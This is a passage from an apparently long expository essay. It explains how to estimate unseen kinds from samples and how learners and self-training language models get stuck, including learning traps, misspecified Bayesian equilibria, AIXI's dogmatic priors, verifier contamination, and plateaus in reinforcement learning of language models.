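Orlitsky and colleagues cut the formula off at many different points and average the results. The errors from neighbouring cut-offs have opposite signs and largely cancel. They proved that this smoothed estimate works for any source up to a *t* of about the logarithm of *n*, and that no method can go substantially further. They measure error as the mean squared error divided by the square of the largest possible answer, *nt*. Always guessing half the maximum never scores worse than 0.25. The smoothed estimate's worst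 score is roughly *n*^(−1/*t*), up to a constant factor. With a million draws, that is 0.001 for *t* = 2 and 0.06 for *t* = 5, but at *t* = 10 it is 0.25, no better than guessing half the maximum. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) describes the change at *t* = 1 as an apparent "elbow", beyond which additional data improve the forecast more slowly.

### What language models know but rarely list

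A language model asked to name theorems will name Pythagoras's repeatedly and may never mention obscure ones that it could also name. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, treated this as a species problem. They asked each of nine language models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the names against reference works such as Wikipedia and a medical database, merged different names for the same thing, and counted how often each item appeared. They then used a smoothed Good–Turing estimate to extrapolate to a sample 100 times as large. The table gives results for five of the models.

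| Model | Theorems listed | Estimated total | Share listed | Diseases listed | Estimated total | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

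ChatGPT-3.5 listed more theorems than the newer ChatGPT-4o, but 4o has the higher estimated total because its list contained a larger share of rare items. Li and colleagues report that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. Only 14 of their 36 estimates for theorems and diseases fall in that range, and the 36 range from 19% to 100%. In two further tasks, retrieving medical literature and inventing dream jobs, most estimates were between 20% and 31%.

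The listed counts are reliable, but the estimated totals are much less so. To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of each model's theorem answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate, but this test extrapolated at most 3-fold, not 100-fold. With 600,000 items and *t* = 100, the worst-case error bound for this kind of smoothing is above 0.8, far worse than the blind guess. The error may be smaller on real data, but nobody has tested that for 100-fold extrapolation.

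Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because their estimates level off at around 80. But the formula they used levels off for any data. If it uses the first eight counts, as suited most of the models best, then for large *t* it approaches

$$8f_1 - 28f_2 + 56f_3 - 70f_4 + 56f_5 - 28f_6 + 8f_7 - f_8$$

This does not depend on *t* at all. The levelling-off is therefore no evidence that the model has run out of theorems.

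The source here also includes the prompt and the sampling settings, not just the model. Clearer instructions, requests for longer lists, and settings that make the model's output more random all raised both the number of theorems listed and the estimated total. A model might explain a theorem well when asked about it by name yet never include it in a list, like the scams in Portuguese. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it.

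### What counts as one kind

Counting kinds requires a rule for deciding when two items are the same kind. Biologists have largely settled this for butterflies, but there is no agreed rule for ideas or pieces of text, and the choice of rule can determine the estimate.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well one model can convey a concept to another in words. As part of this, the researchers collected short instructions that might improve a prompt, such as a request to avoid filler words, and estimated how many they had not yet found. They generated 180 instructions for each of five tasks and merged those that shared enough words. They calculated the overlap between two instructions by dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two combined. For example, "Use no filler words" and "avoid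 all filler words" share two of six different words, an overlap of 33%.

With a merging threshold of 50%, nearly every instruction counted as its own kind and the missing mass stayed near 1, as if the supply were endless. With a threshold of 25%, the same instructions gave finite totals, from about 191 for one task to about 550 for another. The choice of threshold can greatly change the Chao1 estimate. If all 180 instructions count as different, *f*₂ is zero, so the basic formula divides by zero, and a common corrected version gives a total of 180 + (180 × 179)/2, or 16,290.

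Even with one sorting rule, the estimated totals were unstable. For one task, Chao1 gave 337 when a small model proposed the instructions and 1,061 when a leading model did. Leaving out one generation run moved the estimate of 337 to anywhere between 159 and 498. Spangher and colleagues also found that on four of five tasks, instructions that appeared only once improved the prompt more than those that appeared at least three times. A low missing mass means that new kinds will be rare, but they may still matter more than the familiar ones. A spam filter trained without any examples of a scam that empties bank accounts has a serious gap, even if that scam is only one message in 10,000.

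### Repetition in generated ideas

A model that stops producing new ideas has not necessarily exhausted the subject. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. A program converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off at about 200 per topic, or 5% of those generated. Human experts still judged the model's selected ideas more novel on average than those of other experts, so individual ideas could be original even though the full set had little variety.

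The plateau came at least partly from the way researchers generated ideas, so it did not show that only 200 ideas existed. *Nova* (2024) had a model repeatedly plan what to look up next and search for it before proposing more ideas. This produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as the same approach without the planning.

Some of the "duplicates" may also have been different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 even though they expressed different ideas. They used another program to measure similarity, so the rate for research ideas may differ, but even a very low rate would matter when each idea is compared with thousands of earlier ones. If only one pair of different ideas in 1,000 passed the threshold, and the matches were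 independent, a new idea would match at least one of 3,000 earlier ideas about 95% of the time. The count would then level off even if the model kept producing new ideas.

Switching to another model may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Over a range of open-ended questions, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that different companies' models produced strongly similar ideas, which leaned heavily towards digital technology. People seem to vary more. Ideas from independent sessions with a model tend to be less diverse than ideas from independent people, according to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), and *Measuring the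 Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' research ideas cover a substantially narrower range than researchers'.

Closer analysis did not support the claim of two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 of the original project's answers, from 43 models, and applied three standard clustering methods. One gave 4 clusters, another 5, and the third 42 or 44 depending on its settings. They then collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Many of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. The models do repeat themselves, since pairs of answers in the original study passed the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the answers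 already included less common comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably made them more varied.

### Draws that come in batches

All these estimates assume that the draws are independent and the source stays the same. Spam often violates both assumptions. Suppose spammers work in campaigns, each sending 50 copies of a new scam, and the company's 1,000 messages come from 20 campaigns. Every kind appears 50 times and none appears once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, yet the next campaign will almost certainly be a new scam. If the engineers count campaigns instead of messages, they have 20 draws, all of different kinds, and the estimated missing mass is 100%.

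The lists of theorems have a milder form of this problem, because a model that has just named a theorem is unlikely to name it again in the same list. The problem also helps explain why leaving out one run changed the instruction counts so much, since the model had generated each run's instructions together. Shuffling the items smooths the curve of new kinds but does not make the draws independent. An engineer can check for the problem by leaving out whole batches, or by using earlier mail to predict how many new kinds appear in later mail.

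If the company's estimate of 2% passes such checks, the company can expect about one spam message in 50 to be of a kind not yet on file, as long as customers keep receiving the same mix of mail and the engineers keep the same rules for sorting it. This is enough to judge whether collecting more of the same mail is worth the cost. If the figure had been close to zero, more of that mail would have added almost nothing new, and the company would have had to look elsewhere to find out whether its domain was larger.

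## How does a learner get stuck in one part of a domain?

Estimates of the unseen assume that the source supplies cases regardless of what the learner believes. But many learners influence which cases they get, as the spam filter does when customers never check the junk folder. If the filter wrongly treats a shop's receipts as spam, it gets no labels that show the mistake.

### Giving up on the better option

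A small example shows how often this can happen. A learner repeatedly chooses between two options. It knows that option A pays out half the time. Option B pays out 70% of the time, but the learner doesn't know this and at first considers every payout rate equally likely. After *s* payouts and *f* failures from B, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The learner always takes the option with the higher estimate, and picks B when the two are tied. The estimate for B is at least one half exactly when B has paid out at least as often as it has failed. The learner therefore starts with B and stays with it until failures outnumber payouts by one.

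Let *x* be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.3 the first try fails and the learner leaves at once. Otherwise payouts are one ahead, and the learner leaves only if it loses that lead and then falls one further behind. Each of these two drops has probability *x*, because the situation is the same from any starting point, so

$$x = 0.3 + 0.7x^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. If *x* were 1, the balance of payouts over failures would be certain to fall without limit, which is impossible because B pays out more often than it fails. So *x* is 3/7, and the learner abandons the better option forever about 43% of the time. In most of these cases it leaves after a single failure, with an estimate of one third for B.

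From then on the learner takes only A, which succeeds half the time. The learner's forecasts are well calibrated, and its performance stays at 50%. More data from A will never change its estimate for B, although a few dozen tries of B would probably correct it.

The opposite mistake, overestimating an option, corrects itself because the learner keeps choosing the option and finds out how good it really is. If B paid out only 30% of the time, the learner would be certain to leave it eventually, after 2.5 tries on average. An underestimate can persist because the learner stops choosing the option and learns nothing more about it.

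### The hot stove effect

This asymmetry is called the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses it to explain why people and organizations often seem to dislike risk and change. Anyone who repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky options because their results vary. If B had returned 0.7 every time, the learner in the example would have recognized its value on the first try.

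Denrell and March found that learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, because the learner gives an option more chances before dropping it. But the learner also stays longer with options that are truly poor. The bias can appear even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners that just choose an apparently inferior option less often.

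A learner can also get stuck when nothing is random. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) had 101 people play a beekeeper who meets 16 kinds of cartoon bee. The kinds differed in four features, such as having two or six legs and a striped or spotted body. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two of these features, such as six legs and a striped body. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and avoiding a bee earned nothing. Half the players learned whether a bee was dangerous only if they tried to harvest from it, while the others found out even if they avoided it.

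After 64 rounds the players took a test without feedback. Those who had always received feedback chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had received it only when they harvested. The second group's choices also more closely fitted a rule based on a single feature, such as "avoid all bees with six legs". The two groups' earnings did not differ significantly, partly because a few players with full feedback harvested from nearly everything.

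The one-feature rule is a trap because it never produces a visible error. Of the 16 kinds of bee, 12 are friendly. A player who avoids all eight kinds with six legs harvests from eight friendly kinds, misses the other four, and never gets stung. Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a program that learns which features to attend to. The program fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the bees it approached, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees. The trap therefore came from which bees the feedback covered, rather than from a lack of feedback.

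*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), a larger project, found that people kept falling into this trap despite several interventions meant to help them. Players now lost 3 points for a sting and earned 1 for honey. Fewer than a quarter of those who got feedback only when they approached learned the two-feature rule, while most of those with full feedback did. FORRT's online register of replications lists two successful ones for the paper. In one, the groups differed in one-feature behaviour by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

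In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) reversed the payoffs, so that one combination of features earned 3 points and every other combination lost 1. This raised the odds that a player with limited feedback would use the two-feature rule at test about eightfold. They suggest that losses make people more attentive. But the reversal also makes the one-feature rule's mistakes visible, because a player who approaches every six-legged bee now loses a point half the time.

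In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), trapped players watched a partner who used the best rule. Some escaped, but most did not, apparently because they had trouble working out the rule from the partner's choices.

### A wrong model that fits its own data

In these examples, trying the avoided option once would be informative. But a learner whose hypothesis class excludes the truth can remain wrong even if it regularly tries every option. As described earlier, a misspecified Bayesian learner settles on the available hypothesis closest to the truth. When the learner acts, which hypothesis is closest depends on its actions.

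Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, made this precise. Let *σ*(*x*) be how often the learner takes action *x*, *Q*(*y* | *x*) the true probability of outcome *y* after that action, and *Q*_θ(*y* | *x*) its probability under hypothesis *θ*. The misfit of *θ* is

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

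For a single learner, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that is optimal given the learner's belief, where that belief includes only the hypotheses that best fit the data the behaviour produces. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

If the learner never takes an action, *σ*(*x*) = 0 and that action drops out of the sum, so the data don't restrict the learner's beliefs about it. The learner that gave up on option B is in this kind of equilibrium. Its hypothesis class contains the truth, so correcting its beliefs only requires making it try B again.

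The more troubling case is an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. Suppose that a student's successive performances are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that feedback has no effect on them. Because of regression to the mean, the student will usually do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. The instructor's model doesn't allow for this, so the instructor attributes every average change to the feedback.

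Suppose also that the instructor dislikes giving undeserved criticism, with a penalty of 1.81 times the size of the performance criticized. Esponda and Pouzo's formulas then give an equilibrium in which the instructor criticizes every performance below 1, which is 84% of them. Students improve by 0.29 on average after criticism and decline by 1.53 after praise. These figures are correct and make the instructor's policy look right. The instructor already praises and criticizes often, so more experience with either won't help. An instructor whose model allowed for regression to the mean would learn from the same data that feedback has no effect.

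A wrong model can also lead to the right action. Suppose the tax on an income of *z* thousand is *z*²/400 thousand. Someone who earns 100 thousand pays 25 thousand, and would pay about half of any small extra amount. If they wrongly assume that the tax on additional income is a constant percentage, they will estimate a rate of about 50% from incomes near 100 thousand, which is the correct rate for deciding whether to work slightly more. But they would also predict a tax of 75 thousand on an income of 200 thousand, when the true figure is 100 thousand. Their choices would not reveal this error until their income changed a lot.

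### Priors that prevent exploration

A hypothesis class that contains every possibility might avoid these problems. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, comes close to having one. This Bayesian learner gives some prior probability to every environment a computer program could produce, and it takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it exactly, but it shows what a learner could achieve without limits on computation or on its list of hypotheses.

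Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even AIXI can get stuck if it starts with what they call a dogmatic prior. They construct this prior for any computable way of behaving, such as always taking option A. It assigns high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else.

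Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives this punishing world a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, and AIXI's usual mixture of environments the remaining 9%. If the agent deviates from the rule, its expected reward is at most 0.09, even if deviating would bring the highest possible reward in every other world. Option A gives it 0.5, so it stays with A. While it follows the rule, both parts of the prior predict the same results, so no observation can change the 91%. The agent would deviate only if its expected reward from following the rule became very low. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that, in choices like the one between A and B, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any option whose expected reward is above zero.

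This prior is contrived, but the same work proves that no prior on all computable environments makes AIXI explore enough to guarantee that it eventually acts optimally in each of them. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it can remain wrong about the results of actions it doesn't take. A learner with a complete list of hypotheses can therefore still get stuck if its data come from a narrow source.

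Leike and Hutter mention two remedies, optimism and additional exploration. Both help in the two-option example, though optimism makes the problem rarer without eliminating it. An optimistic learner might start as if it had already seen three payouts from B. It would then abandon B only if failures outnumbered real payouts by four, which has a probability of (3/7)⁴, or 3.4%.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, a form of exploration in which the learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it considers each one, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. After one failure with B, a learner with the original prior still gives a 25% probability to B paying out more than half the time, so it tries B again on a quarter of its turns. The new results then correct its estimate. Exploring has a downside, and sometimes the feared punishment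 is real.

### Systems that retrain on their own discoveries

Some AI systems collect data in a loop that resembles these examples. A system generates candidate solutions, such as mathematical proofs, and a verifier checks them. The system stores the accepted ones and trains on them before generating more. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) modelled this loop mathematically in *NOVA* (a different work from the idea-generating *Nova* of 2024). They proved that four conditions are enough for the loop to eventually find every correct item in a finite domain.

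| Condition | Failure if it does not hold |
|---|---|
| The system never loses a correct item it has found | Forgetting |
| Each missing correct item keeps a large enough chance of appearing | Exploration failure |
| The verifier accepts each correct item with at least some fixed probability | Rejection of correct items |
| The verifier never accepts an incorrect item | Contamination |

The second condition requires the sum of an item's chances of appearing, over all rounds in which it is still missing, to be infinite. If an item's chance is 10% in the first round and halves every round, the sum is only 20%, and there is about an 81% chance that the item never appears. If its chance stays at 10%, it is certain to appear eventually.

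Retraining can cause exactly this kind of decline. Let *Q*ₜ(*x*) be the probability that the system generates item *x* in round *t*, *s*ₜ(*x*) the score that retraining gives the item, and *η* the strength of retraining. In the simplest version of the model, items already found score 1 and all others score 0. The next round's probabilities are then

$$Q_{t+1}(x) \propto Q_t(x)\,e^{\eta s_t(x)}$$

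Suppose a theorem has two correct proofs, and the system generates one proof per round, with both equally likely at first. If each retraining doubles the odds in favour of the proof that came up in the first round, the other proof's chance falls to 1/3, then 1/5, 1/9 and so on. The probability that the other proof never appears is about 42%. Avestimehr and colleagues call this lock-in. The system was just as likely to find the missing proof at the start, and lost it only because the other one happened to come up first.

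Their remedy is to anchor each update to a fixed base distribution *B*, for example the original pretrained model. With an anchor of strength *λ*, the update becomes

$$Q_{t+1}(x) \propto Q_t(x)^{\rho}\,B(x)^{1-\rho}\,e^{\gamma s_t(x)}, \qquad \rho=\frac{1}{1+\lambda},\quad \gamma=\frac{\eta}{1+\lambda}$$

Each round now shrinks the first proof's accumulated advantage before adding to it. In the example with *λ* = 1 and the two proofs equally likely under *B*, the odds for the first proof rise towards 2 to 1 but never exceed it. So the second proof always has a chance of at least one third, and the probability that it is still missing after 20 more rounds is at most 0.03%. More generally, if scores differ by at most *L*, no item's probability ever falls below its base probability multiplied by *e*^(−*C*), where *C* is *ηL*/*λ* or the initial distortion relative to the base, whichever is larger.

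But anchoring cannot introduce anything new. If *B*(*x*) is zero, the formula multiplies by zero, and *x* never appears. A language model gives almost every text a probability above zero, but a proof with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is too unlikely to find with any realistic amount of computation. To find it, the system needs something that widens its support, such as a way to combine or mutate earlier solutions, or a person who suggests a different approach. Avestimehr and colleagues argue that such guidance is most useful when the system has found nearly everything it can reach on its own.

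### Diminishing returns and false discoveries

Even a system that can reach everything will slow down. Suppose that correct items differ greatly in how easily they come up, so that the *j*-th most common one has a probability proportional to *j*^(−*α*), with *α* above 1. After *S* correct candidates, counting repeats, the system has probably found the items whose expected number of appearances is at least about one. These are the items up to rank *S*^(1/*α*), apart from a constant factor. If the shares of correct and accepted candidates don't fall towards zero, the cost of *D* different discoveries therefore grows as

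$$R(D) = \Theta(D^{\alpha})$$

The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow at the same rate up to constant factors. With an exponent of 2, doubling the discoveries takes four times as many samples. If the first million samples produce 1,000 discoveries, the next million produce about 414. With an exponent of 1.2, doubling the discoveries takes about 2.3 times as many samples. *NOVA* gives illustrative exponents from 2 for elementary mathematics to 1.05 for open problems, but these are guesses.

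The same law can hold in an infinite domain, where the system never runs out of discoveries but the number it makes per sample still falls towards zero. An engineer who saw only that decline could easily conclude that the domain was nearly exhausted, when the remaining items were just rarer.

The Good–Turing estimate covers only the share of further candidates that would be new to the current batch, and all of those could be wrong or repeat discoveries from earlier rounds. Progress depends on the share of candidates that are both correct and missing from the store. Engineers can estimate that share by checking a batch against the store, if they can reliably recognize correct items.

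That becomes harder as discoveries get rarer. Let *M* be the share of candidates that are correct and new, *U* the share that are wrong, *r* the verifier's acceptance rate for correct items and *δ* its acceptance rate for wrong ones. When each missing item is rare, the share of new acceptances that are wrong is about

$$\frac{\delta U}{rM+\delta U}$$

Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones.

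| Candidates that are correct and new | New acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 98% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. To keep wrong items below 10% of new acceptances in the third row, it could accept only about one in 4,500 wrong candidates. Retraining makes the problem worse, because the system learns to generate more items like the wrong ones it has accepted. A strict proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem by accepting only valid proofs of the stated theorem, but laboratory tests and human judgement make mistakes.

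Contamination can also hide that a system has finished. In the example, about one candidate in 200 is a wrong item that passes the check, even when no correct items are left to find. If these wrong items differ from one another, the store keeps growing at a steady rate, and the system appears to be making progress in a domain it has exhausted.

Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly simplified. It treats knowledge as separate items, which leaves out new concepts and new ways of measuring. It describes retraining as a direct change in probabilities and doesn't model how a neural network's weights change. The coverage theorem gives sufficient conditions but no limit on how long the system will take to finish, and the cost law depends on the assumed pattern of rarity.

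The lock-in result also assumes that, in every round, retraining favours the item already found over the missing one by at least a fixed amount. Real training may do the reverse, because a network that learns one proof might pick up a technique that makes the second proof more likely, so measurements are needed to show whether retraining narrows or widens what a language model can find.

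## What have plateaus in the reinforcement training of language models turned out to be?

Researchers have made such measurements during reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a standard way to train language models in mathematics and programming. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. A program checks the final answer and gives the rollout a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its problem. If 4 of 16 rollouts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. If all 16 rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

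Researchers can directly test whether a language model's plateau was final by saving the model once it stops improving and training two copies of it further. They train one copy with the old settings and the other with one setting changed, such as the number of rollouts or the choice of problems. If only the second copy improves, the old setting was holding the model back. If neither improves, something else may be limiting the model, or the change may have been too small.

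### More attempts at each problem

In 2025 a project called ProRL tested how much a small model with 1.5 billion weights could improve through more training steps alone. The model was trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. It improved for a long time but had levelled off by 3,000 steps, after more than 20,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one chip).

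Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from that model with either 16 rollouts per problem, as before, or 512.

| Rollouts per problem | Extra training | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 56 hours | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 98 hours | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
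| 512 | 174 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The scores for mathematics and puzzles rose slightly and then slipped with 16 rollouts, but all three scores kept rising with 512. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the 512-rollout copy was already ahead after 98 hours. By then it had generated 11.2 million rollouts, about as many as the 10.4 million the 16-rollout copy generated in 134 hours.

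One likely reason is that a model can learn from a rare success only if one of its rollouts succeeds. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 rollouts include a success about 15% of the time, and 512 rollouts include one 99% of the time. Rollouts were useful for training when they came from problems the model answered both rightly and wrongly, and the share that did was 41% with 16 rollouts per problem and 62% with 512.

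Liu and colleagues also propose a less obvious mechanism. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so a right token can lose probability just because no rollout happened to include it. Let *Q*₊ and *Q*₋ be the total probabilities of the right and wrong tokens, *N* the number of rollouts and *η* the size of the training step. If right tokens earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, a single step changes *Q*₊ by

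$$\Delta Q_+ = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(1-S)\,Q_-A + (S+1)\,Q_+B + S\,(Q_+U_- - Q_-U_+)\Big]$$

*A* is the sum of the squared probabilities of the right tokens that the rollouts included, and *B* is the same sum for the wrong ones. *U*₊ and *U*₋ are the corresponding sums for the right and wrong tokens that the rollouts missed. *S* is the total probability of the included right tokens minus that of the included wrong ones. The first two terms are never negative, but the third can be.

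Suppose two tokens are right, X with probability 10% and Y with 50%, and a great many wrong tokens share the other 40%. If the only rollout includes X, then *S* is 0.1. The first term is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.0036, and the third is about −0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25, or −0.01. The sum is negative because X gains less probability than Y loses. The model therefore becomes less likely to pick a right token, even though its only attempt was right.

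With more rollouts this happens less often. A token with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of being missing from all of 16 rollouts, but only a 0.6% chance with 512. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, which had 10,000 right tokens among 128,000, some right tokens lost probability when *N* was small, but all of them gained when it was very large. But the formula covers one token and one step, while real answers contain many tokens and training takes thousands of steps. It offers a plausible reason for the real model's plateau but doesn't prove that this was the cause.

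The advantage of 512 rollouts was also small but statistically clear, at a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 test problems after about 140 hours. Liu and colleagues tested one model and only two numbers of rollouts, and on a few benchmarks neither copy improved consistently. The 512-rollout copy also worked on 128 problems per step instead of 512 and had a higher learning rate, so the number of rollouts was not the only difference between the copies.

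Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, later tried 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem on three other models. Training with few rollouts improved quickly and then plateaued, while training with more kept improving for longer, so an early plateau can come from using too few rollouts. The best number rose with the computing budget but eventually stopped rising, and 2,048 rollouts did no better than 512.

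This pattern helps explain a result that seems to contradict *BroRL*. In *GlyphBench* (2026), language models trained to play Snake scored 0.824 on the easiest version with groups of 32 rollouts and 0.585 with groups of 512. Each run had only 25,600 rollouts in total, so the smaller groups allowed 16 times as many updates. *BroRL* used about 20 million rollouts, enough for large groups and many updates. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) is harder to reconcile with *BroRL*. Training with 5 rollouts and with 64 reached similar peaks on school mathematics problems, so too few rollouts can't be the cause of every plateau.

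### New problems for the same model

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, started from the same stalled model but changed the problems. They wrote 400 programs that generate problems and check answers, each for a different task, such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku or finding integrals. When the model gets at least 90% of the problems right at a task's current hardest level, the program adds a harder level, for example with longer lists.

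The model's average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours. A copy that continued training on the old problems gained 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. ProRL's researchers supplied that copy, and its GPU hours match the 56-hour, 64-chip row in the table above, so other training settings may have differed as well as the problems. Zeng and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on another model with an identical training setup, and training on their problems gave scores about 2 points higher than training on a strong collection of mathematics problems.

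Smaller experiments show how a fixed set of problems can cause a plateau. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model to sort only very short lists, it eventually got every problem right, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. The model had nothing left to learn from those lists, but it could still learn to sort longer ones. When they mixed all difficulties from very easy to very hard, the model never ran out of problems, but it learned slowly because few were at a useful level. Adjusting the difficulty during training avoided both the plateau and the slow learning.

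The variety of tasks mattered too. Models trained on 256 tasks did better on 50 unfamiliar tasks than models trained on 16, 4 or 1. A program for one task, such as sorting lists, can already generate endless problems, so a program for a new task helps by adding a new kind of data rather than a larger quantity.

Two different changes thus got the same model past the same plateau, so the plateau can't be attributed to the number of rollouts alone or to the problems alone. We can't tell from the two gains which limit mattered more, because the studies used different benchmarks and changed more than one setting.

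### Loss of variety in a model's attempts

A plateau can also develop because training makes a model's rollouts too alike. Researchers measure their variety by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If a model is equally likely to choose either of two ways to continue, the entropy is 0.69. If it chooses one of them 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.06, and 16 rollouts will usually all choose that one.

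According to *R^3* (2026), Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that entropy tends to collapse early in reinforcement learning, which limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model tries fewer alternatives as training reinforces its past successes. This loop resembles the lock-in of self-training systems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, and finds that models with a more severe collapse are also worse calibrated.

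The effects of right and wrong rollouts on entropy don't cancel out, even though the advantages for each problem average zero. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*. Learning from a right rollout usually lowers entropy and learning from a wrong one usually raises it, but both effects are stronger for rollouts that the model gave a higher probability. Right rollouts tend to be more probable, so entropy falls overall.

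Li and colleagues use this to control the entropy directly. When it falls below a target range, their program trains only on the wrong rollouts, and when it rises above the range, only on the right ones. They compared this with standard training on a model with 4 billion weights. Between 100,000 and 400,000 training samples, the standard model's accuracy on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 9.9% to 9.4%. With entropy control, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 16.2% on the same training problems, so the standard model had stopped improving while there was still more to learn from them.

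Keeping entropy high is not enough, though. With a fixed entropy target, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples, apparently because the improving model produced too few wrong rollouts to learn from. Steadily lowering the target during training worked best. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also found that their standard way of maintaining variety helped on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones.

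### Does the training add abilities?

Getting past a plateau doesn't show that a model can do anything new. It may have become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. To find out, researchers use pass@*N*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. Pass@1 is its ordinary accuracy. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *N* attempts is

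$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 25.5% to 45%, but its average pass@1,024 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning improved models' results with few attempts but reduced the range of problems they could solve with many. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, found something similar in a one-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same 100,000 problems. Its accuracy improved until between 8 and 16 passes through the problems, but the share it could solve at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) fell sharply after 4 passes. They concluded that the training mainly made the model more confident in answers it could already produce. If that is all such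 training can do, accuracy can never exceed the share of problems the model could already solve given enough attempts, and a plateau near that share is final for the method.

In *EvoLM*, however, training did not always reduce this share. Reinforcement learning raised pass@16 on mathematics from 47.6% to 58.4% for one of the models with 4 billion weights. The losses came with prolonged training, and the experiments covered only small models and one reinforcement learning algorithm.

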